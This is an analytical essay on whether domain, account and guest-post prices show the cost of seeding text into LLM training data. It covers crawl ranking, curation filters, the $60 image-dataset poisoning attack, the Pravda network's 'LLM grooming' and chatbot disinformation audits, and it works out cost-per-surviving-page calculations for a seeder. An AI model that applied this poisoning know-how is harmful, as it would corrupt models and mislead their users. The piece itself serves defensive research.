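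Auction prices could be better evidence of whether the rule worked. If it did, names with strong links should have become cheaper after March 2024 compared with similar names without them. The auction listings that Ge and colleagues collected run from about ten weeks before the announcement to eight months after it, so a researcher could make this comparison by adding link data for each name. Dynadot's median prices can't be used for this because they all date from well after the rule.

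A few other prices show only that well-linked names are still worth something. In the TechCrunch article, from about 2022, one specialist seller was asking $350 to $5,500 for aged domains. Sable Squirrel's average of about $2,700, from purchases between 2023 and 2026, is in the middle of that range. But the seller's figures are asking prices and the average comes from auctions that one unusual buyer won, so comparing them could miss even a large fall in the price of an ordinary linked domain.

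Sable Squirrel's activity doesn't prove that the rule failed or that it worked. The operation kept buying expired domains into 2026, but its domain registrations peaked in 2024. An operation may register fewer domains because it already has enough.

The operation is also a poor guide to ordinary search spam. A site that reviews mattresses for commission depends on visitors from Google and is worth little if Google demotes it. A piracy and gambling operation can reach its audience in other ways. Its operators may value an old domain because security filters allow it or because visitors and other websites still use the address, and Google's rule doesn't reduce those benefits.

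Such an operation may also need each domain for less time. Suppose a spam site earns $100 a month until Google demotes it, with a 5% chance of demotion at the end of each month. It will last 20 months on average and earn $2,000. If the rule raised the monthly chance to 20%, the site would last five months on average and earn $500, so its owner should be willing to pay $1,500 less for the domain. An operator who expected to lose the domain after one month, perhaps because internet providers would block it, would earn $100 either way and have no reason to bid less. The rule could therefore have removed most of a domain's value to the owner of a mattress-review site while leaving Sable Squirrel's purchases almost unchanged.

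## Which signs of reputation a training crawl takes into account

People who build training sets do not have to treat an old domain the way Google does. A model learns from a page only if a crawler fetches it and a curation pipeline keeps it. Several projects publish how they carry out these stages, and their papers show where the history of a domain, an account or a link matters.

### How Common Crawl chooses what to fetch

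No later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched, as Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. Common Crawl says its crawler uses two link scores, PageRank and harmonic centrality, to guide its choices. According to Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, harmonic centrality is the main one and guides both which hosts the crawler visits and how many pages it fetches from each. A host is the part of a web address that names the site, such as en.wikipedia.org.

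Harmonic centrality measures how few clicks separate a site from all the others. For each other site, count the links on the shortest path to the site in question, and divide 1 by that number. The score is the sum of the results:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), over all sites u other than v

Here d(u, v) is the number of clicks from u to v. A site with no path to v adds nothing.

The formula above counts clicks towards the site, although Common Crawl's own explanation describes them as leading out of it. If outward clicks counted, anyone could raise a site's score by linking to popular sites, yet Common Crawl recommends the measure because it is harder to game than PageRank. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) also describes the measure as favouring pages with many incoming links.

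Suppose a hundred sites link to a newspaper, and the newspaper links to a charity. The charity is one click from the newspaper and two clicks from each of the hundred sites, so it scores 1 + 100 × ½ = 51. The table compares it with other sites in the same small web.

| Site | Incoming links | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 100 sites | 100 |
| Charity's domain | The newspaper | 51 |
| Charity's domain, if better known | The newspaper and 9 of the 100 sites | 55.5 |
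| New domain | 10 junk sites that nobody links to | 10 |
| New domain | A paid link from the newspaper | 51 |

At this stage, a dropped domain keeps its old reputation under a new owner. As with PageRank, the charity's domain would keep its score of 51 for as long as the newspaper's link stays online.

But a single paid link from the newspaper gives a new domain the same score. The first link from a well-connected site provides most of the benefit, and nine more links raise the charity's score by less than a tenth. A domain with hundreds of old links therefore has a smaller advantage in harmonic centrality than buyers might expect from its auction price, although a small difference in score could still move the domain a long way in the ranking.

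Junk links add few points by comparison. According to *CC rank checker*, a third-party tool, Common Crawl's October 2026 graph has 135 million domains. If 50 million of them were five clicks away from a site on average, they would contribute about 10 million points. A thousand junk sites linking directly to it would add only a thousand points.

Common Crawl rebuilds the graph regularly, and *CC rank checker* lists three recent crawls as the basis of the October release. A link in a ten-year-old article should therefore still count if the crawler has fetched the article again. Ostendorff found that hosts kept much the same order over 15 months, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. These figures cover all hosts together, so they don't show what happens to a domain after it lapses. Single sites can also move a long way, as when the software company Help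 Scout's domain rose from 88,190th to 2,239th between the September and October releases.

A high rank may matter less to a seeder than to a large publisher. Ostendorff compared how many pages Common Crawl had discovered on each of 5.65 million hosts with how many it had fetched. For most hosts, it had fetched nearly all the discovered pages. A site with forty essays probably doesn't need a high rank to get them all crawled, as long as the crawler finds the site and its pages. But the comparison covers only hosts already in the crawl, so it can't show how many small sites the crawler never visited.

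When a score applies to a whole host, the age of an account there makes no difference. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) gives every page the link score of its host, so a post on facebook.com, one of the most central hosts, gets the same score whether the account is a day or ten years old. An account's standing matters before the crawl, because moderators may remove a newcomer's post.

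### Proposals to crawl by content

Links are not a very good guide to useful training text. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. When it took hosts in order of harmonic centrality, a link-based measure, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a crawler that took hosts at random, depending on the text classifier used to measure quality. A crawler given each host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

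Craw4LLM ranks pages by how useful their text looks for training. It fetches newly discovered pages, scores each one with a text classifier, and follows the links on the best pages first. Yu and colleagues tested it in a simulation on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. The crawler started from 10,000 random pages and collected 20 million, which they used to train a small language model. For comparison, they trained another model on pages from the highest-scoring tenth of the whole index.

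| How the crawler chose its 20 million pages | Benchmark score, as a share of the yardstick |
|---|---|
| Text classifier (Craw4LLM) | 95.3% |
| At random | 78.1% |
| Number of incoming links | 69.5% |

The comparison slightly favors Craw4LLM, because the classifier did not filter the other two crawlers' pages before training. When those crawlers collected twice as many pages and the classifier picked the better half, their results rose to 87.7% and 83.3%. Extrapolating from their results, Yu and colleagues estimate that Craw4LLM needs 21% as many pages as the link-based crawler to get the same result, or 48% if the count includes pages that Craw4LLM fetched only to score.

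A crawler like Craw4LLM would give a used domain no priority for its old links, though the links would still help it find the domain. Yu and colleagues also found that high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages, so a link from a high-scoring page could lead Craw4LLM to a site earlier.

Ostendorff proposes a less demanding method, which fetches three pages from each host and returns for more where those three score well. In simulations it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The method would score a domain that had changed hands on the new owner's pages. Ostendorff works for Common Crawl, which may make the method more likely to be used in a real crawl, but so far it has only been simulated on pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

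### From Reddit votes to text classifiers

WebText, the dataset OpenAI built in 2019 to train GPT-2, is the clearest case of reputation deciding what a model is trained on. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the pages outside Wikipedia that were linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. The rule was based on the post's score, not the account's age or the linked domain's history. An established account could still help, because it could post in subreddits that blocked new accounts.

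For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on examples from WebText, Wikipedia and books, then used it to filter Common Crawl. A page could now pass because its text resembled pages that Reddit users had recommended, even if nobody had recommended that page.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) took this further with a classifier trained on two sets of good examples: high-scoring posts in r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people explain things simply, and synthetic instructions with model answers. The pipeline kept the 10% of pages that most resembled these examples. A model trained on those pages scored 41.0 on a set of benchmark tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 34.7 when the good examples came from OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText.

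DCLM used karma to help choose the training examples for its classifier, but the finished classifier takes only text as input. It gives the same text the same score whether the post had 5,000 karma or none, so a seeder gains nothing at this step by buying a well-regarded account.

The DCLM team also tested whether link reputation would improve the selection. They began with pages that had passed basic filters and trained small models on different subsets. Without further selection, the model scored 27.5. Keeping the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank lowered the score to 26.1, while the text classifier raised it to 30.2. The team says it could not sufficiently explore variation between runs, so the 1.4-point drop might be chance, but there is no sign that PageRank helped.

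Language may explain part of this result. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier, trained on English examples, gives much higher scores to non-English hosts than to English ones. Across all hosts, those with high centrality tended to score slightly lower. Among English hosts alone, they tended to score slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.06, so link position is still a very weak predictor of the quality of a page's text.

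Badoni and colleagues did find link position useful for choosing training text. They measured how often each host lies on the shortest path between two others, then trained a model on equal amounts of text from the most and least central hosts. The model averaged 41.4% on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8% for one trained on a random selection. Combining link position with DCLM's text scores raised the average to 43.8%. If developers adopted the equal mixture, a domain's links would affect whether its pages were included. But half the text would come from the least central hosts, which presumably include many obscure sites, so a seeder might do as well with a new domain that hardly anyone links to.

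### What recent pipelines do with the address

Recent open pipelines use a page's web address mainly to keep pages out. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a second filter that scores addresses by the words in them. Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb dataset and its multilingual successor, *FineWeb2* (2025), block adult sites. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains.

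These filters remove only a small share of pages. The address filter in *Olmo 3* (2025), which looks for banned words, removed about 1% of the pool, while all the rule-based steps together removed 76%. *CuraWeb* (2026) used a longer list of spam and adult domains and removed 5.5% of documents, from 41.4 billion to 39.1 billion.

A blocklist can filter out a domain with a bad history, but it doesn't favor one with a good history. A domain that a respected charity used for fifteen years and a domain registered yesterday both pass if neither is on the list. Buying an expired domain can even backfire, because some of the domains that buyers re-register were once malicious and could be on a pipeline's blocklist.

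The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, November 2026) gives an unusually full list of what a current pipeline measures. It names about forty signals for web pages, such as word counts, repeated phrases and the results of text classifiers. The only one about the domain is its category on a public blocklist. Deduplication, rules and a quality classifier reduced Beam's English web text from 101 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 6.7 trillion. Reflection AI also used a text classifier to choose the best-scoring pages, which it repeated up to about twice in training.

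Beam does use reputation when it handles computer code. When several repositories contain identical files, the pipeline selects the copy from the repository with the most stars and forks, which are signs of popularity on code-sharing sites. Because the files are identical, this choice doesn't change the text the model is trained on, so a seeder who bought stars for a repository would not get any new code past this step.

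According to Ostendorff's review of the field, production pipelines come close to using the link graph only through domain blocklists and collections that start from links shared on social media. The filters otherwise use only the text. FineWeb, DCLM's final dataset, Olmo 3, CuraWeb and JoyAI-LLM Flash all follow this pattern, and none of the steps described above gives a page credit for its domain's age, links or past content.

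These choices can last for years because developers reuse one another's datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) took most of its web text from DCLM and from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, and relied largely on their original filtering. DCLM's pool contains only pages that Common Crawl collected before 2023. Text that a seeder publishes today cannot enter that part of a new model's training data, whatever domain it is on.

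### Copies and repeated crawls

FineWeb does not favour reputable sites when it removes duplicates, although deduplication could do so, for example by keeping a newspaper's copy of an article and discarding the others. Its software looks for documents that are at least about 75% similar, groups them, and keeps one at random from each group. If the same essay appeared on a university's site and nine junk sites, the university's copy would have a one in ten chance of being kept.

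A page that stays online and passes the filters in twenty Common Crawl snapshots can appear in FineWeb twenty times, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or two, and FineWeb combines 96 of them. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, but this hardly improved their models. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better and left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

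This rewards a site for staying in the crawl, and a good position in the link graph may help it stay. It doesn't reward the buyer of an old domain for the years before the purchase, when the domain carried somebody else's text. Other pipelines, such as CuraWeb, remove the advantage altogether by looking for exact copies across all their snapshots, which in CuraWeb's case cover twelve years.

### Whether models learn to trust a source

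In ordinary pretraining, the model gets the text of each page without its address. It can recognise the source only from clues in the text, such as the name of the newspaper. If developers added the addresses, a model might learn which sites to rely on. It could then rely on a domain's new content because of the reputation the domain had under its previous owner.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tagged statements in a synthetic dataset with random strings, one for useful statements and another for unhelpful ones. They trained a language model on these statements and then on new ones. The model made more use of the new statements tagged with the string that had marked useful text. The strings worked a little like source names, but they were not web addresses.

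*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li mixed invented biographies with unrelated text. A model could recall more of the biographies when a special marker came before each one. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the marker helped the model recognise a high-quality source, and compared it to putting a site's address in front of each page. The experiment had only two synthetic sources, one much more informative than the other, whereas the web has millions of sites of mixed quality.

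Gao and colleagues tried the idea with real addresses. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. For the last 10% they left it out, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens of DCLM text averaged 56.7% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for one trained in the usual way. The usual method needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding the addresses reduced the data needed by a third.

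The model also learned to associate addresses with kinds of text. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% after a trivia site's address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

The faster learning seems to come mainly from information about which documents belong together, rather than from trust in sources. In another experiment, they replaced every site's name with a random string, which showed which documents came from the same site but not which site it was. The average was still 56.7%. Short descriptions of each document's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6%.

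Later studies had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full addresses sped up training, but quality scores and topic labels did not. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels also helped if they were detailed enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that training with metadata made models worse at tasks with short prompts.

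None of the three main studies tested a domain that changed hands, though a corpus that covers many years can contain pages from several owners of the same domain. Suppose a developer trained a model on pages with their addresses, including both the old policy posts from samefacts.com and its later streaming pages. The model might treat the new pages as it had learned to treat the old ones, which would give the buyer some of the blog's reputation. It might also learn from the streaming pages that the address is no longer a useful signal. An experiment could settle this by switching one site's text partway through training and measuring how much the model learned from the new text, compared with the same text under an address it had not seen.

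### Standing and a place on a list

The best-known price for getting material into training data is $60. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated that this sum would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

Each of these datasets lists the web addresses and captions of images but doesn't include the images, so everyone who wants them has to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domains have expired since the lists were made. Whoever registers such a domain can supply a different picture for the same caption to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

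Carlini and colleagues confirmed that people were still downloading the images. They registered six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. Over about six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They served no images, and they found no evidence of such an attack on the two datasets they checked.

The $60 buys control of addresses that are already on the list. The makers of the list chose each address when it led to a different picture, and the download software requests it without checking the domain's links, age or reputation. This is much like the leftover traffic to veinteractive.com. The price was low partly because Carlini and colleagues counted only names available at a registrar's ordinary price, and started with those that hosted the most images per dollar. An attacker didn't need a domain with a good reputation,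 and so didn't have to outbid a buyer like Sable Squirrel.

The figure doesn't carry over to text from Common Crawl, which stores a copy of each page when it fetches it. Registering the charity's domain in 2026 doesn't change the charity's pages in a 2022 snapshot. The new owner's text can enter only a later snapshot, and then it has to pass every filter on its own merits. DCLM rejects nine in ten of the pages that reach its classifier, so controlling a given share of the pages in a crawl doesn't guarantee the same share of the training set. Carlini and colleagues include RefinedWeb in their table of exposed datasets, but presumably because it lists the addresses of images that appeared beside its text.

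The attack on image lists has also become harder. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a digital fingerprint of each image, and the most popular download program can reject an image that doesn't match. COYO-700M has only a looser kind of fingerprint, and an attacker could alter an image to match it. Carlini and colleagues note that three large datasets with lists of addresses came out without any such protection after the first version of their paper.

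The lists used in text pipelines usually contain whole collections. Developers often add Wikipedia, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to their web data because they already consider them good. Text from these collections can skip the filters for ordinary web pages. An account's record could matter here, because a contributor whose edits survive has text in the next copy of the site. The site's volunteers judge that record before any developer collects the data.

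### What closed laboratories keep to themselves

All of this evidence comes from open projects or companies that publish their methods. Penedo et al. write that developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, and that even the makers of some freely downloadable models, such as Llama 3, have not released their training data. Paris et al. say that the web data used to train GPT and Llama builds on Common Crawl, so link position probably affects some of the text these models are trained on. But OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, which could use quite different rules to choose pages.

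Even Beam's detailed report doesn't rule out an earlier role for reputation. The web text came from outside suppliers and from what the report calls "a high-value subset of Common Crawl". If a supplier prefers well-known sites, a domain's reputation could determine whether a page is in the pool before any of the forty signals is applied.

Google has both a search engine and language models, so it could use its search tools to select training text. Its sister company DeepMind did this for an earlier model, Gopher, when it used Google's SafeSearch filter to remove explicit pages from the training data. Outsiders can't check whether Google also uses its site-quality scores in this way. If it does, a domain that Google demotes under the 2024 rule could be worth less to a seeder who hopes to influence Google's models.

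## Do market prices show what seeding would cost?

Anyone can look up the price of a used domain, an aged account or a sponsored article. Nobody publishes a price for getting text into a model's training data. It would be convenient if the market prices could serve as an estimate, and there is a reasonable argument that they can:

1. Training crawls and curation pipelines favour reputable sources.
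2. The favour passes to whoever buys the source.
3. Search engines' penalties make bought reputation scarce, for seeders as well as for spammers.
4. Reputation is a large part of what a seeder has to pay for.

If all four premises hold, market prices should roughly follow the cost of seeding, and a developer could judge the threat by watching the auctions.

### How far the favour goes

The first two premises hold mainly at the crawling stage, where a domain's old links still count for its new owner. The filters in recent open pipelines don't favor a page because of its domain's history.

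The chance that a page ends up in a training set is q = c × f, where c is the chance that the crawler fetches the page and f is the chance that the filters then keep it. With filters like these, f is the same on an old domain as on a new one, so buying the old one can raise only c. On a small site that the crawler has already found, c may be high anyway.

A defender of the argument can reply that only crawled pages reach the filters, and that closed laboratories may give reputation more weight, which would also raise f. Outsiders can't check that, but they can work out how big the advantage would have to be to be worth paying for.

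### The cost of a surviving page

Suppose a seeder pays D for a domain and publishes n pages on it, each of which costs w to write. The total cost is D + n·w. On average n·q of the pages survive, so each surviving page costs

(D + n·w) / (n·q)

A used domain is better value than a new one only if it multiplies q by more than it multiplies the total cost. At an assumed 10 cents each, 100 machine-written pages on a new $10 domain cost $20 in total. The purchases in Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) average about $2,700. On a domain at that price, the same pages would cost $2,710, about 135 times as much, so each page would have to be about 135 times as likely to survive. For the same money, the seeder could put 100 pages on each of about 135 new domains.

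| Text to publish | Rise in q needed for a $50 domain | Rise in q needed for a $2,700 domain | Domain's share of the cost at $2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pages at $0.10 | 3-fold | 135-fold | 99.6% |
| 10,000 pages at $0.10 | 1.04-fold | 3.7-fold | 73% |
| 100 pages at $50 | 1.01-fold | 1.5-fold | 35% |

An expensive domain was easier to justify when people had to write every page. A seeder who had already spent $5,000 on essays might sensibly add $2,700 to improve their chances by half. Cheap machine-written text makes the purchase much harder to justify, because the seeder can make up for a low survival rate by publishing more. This holds even though the domain becomes almost the whole expense, which seems to support the premise that reputation is a large part of the cost.

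The value of an old domain is also limited because q can't exceed 100%. If more than about 0.74% of pages on a new domain survive, the $2,700 domain can't be worth its price for 100 cheap pages, even if every page on it survived. If 10% survive on the new domain, an old domain can raise survival at most tenfold, so a seeder should pay no more than $190 for it. An expensive reputation is therefore worth buying for a small batch of cheap text only where a filter blocks nearly all pages on new domains.

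Subreddits that require a minimum karma have this kind of filter. A new account has no chance there, however much it posts, so the price of an aged account is a fair guide to the cost of meeting the minimum. In a subreddit with no minimum, a $75 account making 100 posts at ten cents each is better value than a $5 account making the same posts only if its posts are at least about 5.7 times as likely to survive.

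A sponsored article is harder to justify on these terms. The average guest post in BuzzStream's survey costs $461, while a page on the new domain costs 20 cents. To be worth the price, the article would have to be about 2,300 times as likely to survive as that page.

The formula's weakest point is that it treats all surviving pages as equal. Other sites may copy an article from a well-known site, so one purchase may put several copies into the crawl. A page may also influence a model more if its text names a respected newspaper. Either effect would justify a higher price. Nobody has measured them, but to explain the price of the guest post, together they would have to multiply its value by thousands.

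The formula also assumes that q stays the same however many pages the seeder publishes. On a very large site q probably falls, because a host's link score affects how many of its pages Common Crawl takes, and deduplication removes some of the extra pages. A seeder with unlimited cheap text would then have a reason to buy a better-linked domain, but could instead spread the text over many cheap ones.

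### Search penalties and holding times

A penalty from Google probably hurts seeders and spammers to different degrees, because they need the domain for different lengths of time. The premise about scarcity depends on the harm being about equal.

The calculation for a commercial buyer is the same as for the mattress-review site. If an old domain earns $300 a month, raising the monthly chance of a penalty from 5% to 50% cuts its expected earnings by 90%, from $6,000 to $600.

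Suppose a seeder needs a crawler to capture the site once within a month. In the worst case, any penalty arrives just before the crawler and prevents the capture. The seeder's chance of success then falls by a little under half, from 95% to 50%.

Stricter enforcement could therefore make it easier for the seeder to buy reputation at auction. If one capture is worth $2,000 to the seeder, the domain is worth $1,900 to the seeder under the lenient regime and $1,000 under the strict one. The commercial buyer would outbid the seeder under the lenient regime but would stop at $600 under the strict one, so the seeder would get the domain for a little over $600.

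Even that example exaggerates the risk to the seeder. A page that Google penalises stays online, and Common Crawl and other crawlers can still fetch it. Unless a crawler uses Google's decisions to filter pages, the penalty may not reduce the chance that the page is collected.

A seeder who wants a page to appear many times in a dataset such as FineWeb needs repeated captures, and so has more to lose. If a penalty did stop the crawl, the expected number of monthly captures would fall from 19 to one, a larger proportional loss than the commercial buyer's.

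The best defence of the premise is that developers may rely on search engines' judgements about sites. Google could leave demoted sites out of its own training data, and other developers could license lists of sites to exclude. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) suggests a "dynamic exclusion list" of sites that researchers have attributed to hostile states. If developers widely adopted such lists, seeders would face enforcement too.

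It still might not push them towards the auctions. An exclusion list removes a listed site whatever its age, so an operator who expects to be listed would do better with names that cost $10 to replace. A list of approved publishers would have the opposite effect, because it would shut out newcomers completely, and a lapsed domain still on it could be worth a great deal until someone updated the list.

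### What the Pravda network spent on names

We can check this reasoning against real campaigns. The largest that may have targeted language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in July 2025.

CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and late October 2026. The network was still adding about 18,000 a day. All its articles are copies of posts from Telegram channels, Russian state media and official websites.

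The Pravda network has spent very little on domain names. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) lists 37 domains that the network used at first, each combining "pravda" with a country code. The network then moved most of its sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com, such as one beginning with "france". A domain's owner can create subdomains without paying a registrar for each one. The researchers say the network moved partly because other people held some of the names that fitted the original pattern. It could have tried to buy those names, but it seems to have done without them.

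At an ordinary $10 each, 37 domain names would cost $370 a year, or a few thousandths of a cent for each article published so far. A $2,700 domain would also have been a trivial expense. For a campaign of this size, the price of reputation is too small a part of the total cost to indicate what that total is.

The most common figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024, and it is probably wrong. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles on ten sites over 48 hours in early 2025 and scaled the result up to a yearly rate for the whole network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) and other reports then gave that rate as the total for 2024. CheckFirst attributes 6.8 million articles to 2025 and 5.2 million to 2026, which leaves only about 3 million of its total for 2023 and 2024 together. CheckFirst removed possible duplicates, which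 may explain part of the difference. The American Sunlight Project's rate turned out to be much too low for 2025.

The network may not be a seeder. The American Sunlight Project thinks the network's main audience is automated because the sites have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. It calls the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". It also offers two other explanations. The operators may want to saturate the web so that more people come across their claims, or to make the claims seem to come from many sources. All three explanations could be true at once.

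### Links without a purchase

The network has gained many links without any known purchase. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside websites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. The researchers reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English, and 81% of those pages treated the article as a credible source. They included pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. About 40% of the linking pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in the headline, which suggests that writers came across the network's copies while looking for material on those subjects.

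CheckFirst and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) also found that Wikipedia editors had cited the Pravda network, with more than 1,900 links across 44 language editions. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that most of these links led to crimea-news.com, which the researchers had identified as the network's first site. The network's standing on Wikipedia therefore appears to have come mainly from its own old site.

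Common Crawl archived more of the network's pages over much the same period. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from the English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably come to treat the domain as more valuable. Links may not be the only cause, because the site was also publishing more all the time and gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easier to collect.

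This is the best real-world support for the premise that crawls favour reputable sources. A new network with a huge number of pages seems to have been almost entirely excluded at first, but it got in after about a year by publishing copied text until people linked to it. An auction price puts an upper limit on what a well-informed seeder would pay for links like these. It doesn't show what they cost to get in other ways, and some operators may get them for nothing.

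The 40,000 pages are also a small share of the site's output. The English-language site had published 2.4 million articles by October 2026, so even allowing for a year's growth, the crawler had probably missed the great majority. At this network's cost per article, its operators could afford to have most of their articles missed.

### Retrieval and training

Much of the alarm about the Pravda network comes from tests of chatbots that can search the web. Such a chatbot may base its answer on a page published that morning. A site that these chatbots often retrieve may have had no effect on their training, and blocking the site would stop the retrieval at once.

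In the best-known test, the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Moscow-based network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". But the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presented the result alongside a statement that the material enters training data. The test didn't examine whether it does.

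Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the NewsGuard audit for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme. They also said that the audit used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

They then ran their own audit in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four instances of each in Manchester and four in Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

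Ten of the 13 prompts produced all 34 references. Five of these ten came from NewsGuard, and the other five closely matched very specific stories on Pravda sites. The remaining three prompts concerned well-known claims that reputable outlets had debunked, and they produced no references. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of "data voids", subjects on which hardly anyone reliable has written, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

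Alyukov and colleagues present good evidence about data voids, though it comes from only 13 prompts. Their case against grooming is weaker. They reason that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda across all kinds of prompts, but a model that had learned the network's claims in training could repeat them without linking to anything. The two explanations are also compatible, since an operator might choose data voids on purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create them.

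In October 2026, GDI questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics on which it had found little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. This is consistent with the 5% in the earlier audit, because GDI chose topics on which chatbots were most likely to fail. The result suggests that a seeder's costs depend heavily on the topic. If no reputable site has covered it, a new domain has no reputable competitor, so the seeder has little reason to pay for an old one.

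For training, the best evidence comes from DFRLab, which gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue word for word. DFRLab used a base model, which has not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot and so tends to carry on with the text it is given. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. The test therefore could not show whether models had learned from those articles, so DFRLab tried other material.

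| Material | In Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article about Ukrainian biolabs by RT, a Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Recent News, the main site of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages | No |
| A paid press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Text readable by crawlers | Almost word for word |

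The Glassbridge articles failed because their text appeared only after a browser ran the page's scripts. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so buying a better domain would not have helped.

DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that getting into Common Crawl doesn't guarantee getting into a model. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta filtered those pages out. A model usually has to be trained on a passage many times before it can recite it, and this one may have been trained on each of the 10,000 pages only once or twice. The RT article and the press release probably existed in many copies. If so, both successes are consistent with wide distribution mattering more than the history of any one domain.

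The press release is also the only case here where someone paid for placement and the text is known to have reached a model. CGTN paid a distribution service to send the text to many sites, which is a different product from an aged domain or a link.

### What other campaigns bought

Other known campaigns have mostly used new, cheap domains. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that set up at least 300 websites in 2025 and filled many of them with text from its own versions of Meta's Llama 3. The network registers domains in batches, including 35 for American audiences on one day. Three hundred domains at $10 each would cost $3,000, about as much as one of Sable Squirrel's better purchases.

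Doppelgänger also treats domain names as disposable. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examined 48 Doppelgänger domains and found cheap domain endings, registrations of one or two years, and "no evidence of long-term brand cultivation". About 60% of the names imitated established news outlets, which let the operators use those outlets' reputations without buying them.

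Some operators want older domains but age their own. DomainTools' *Domain Registrars Powering Russian Disinformation* reports that Russian groups now register names months before using them, so that the names look more legitimate. This costs only the registration fee. It can't supply a decade of links, but it limits what a planner should pay for age alone.

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published by Bloomberg, describes 73 leaked files that include plans by the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. According to one planning document, the project had created 200,000 web pages for Germany and had a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The files don't name the German sites, but the reporters found three copies of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, on domains registered in January 2026.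 The sites' internet provider suspended all three in June. Unlike a search penalty, the suspension would stop crawlers from capturing the sites again, but crawlers had already had access to them for months.

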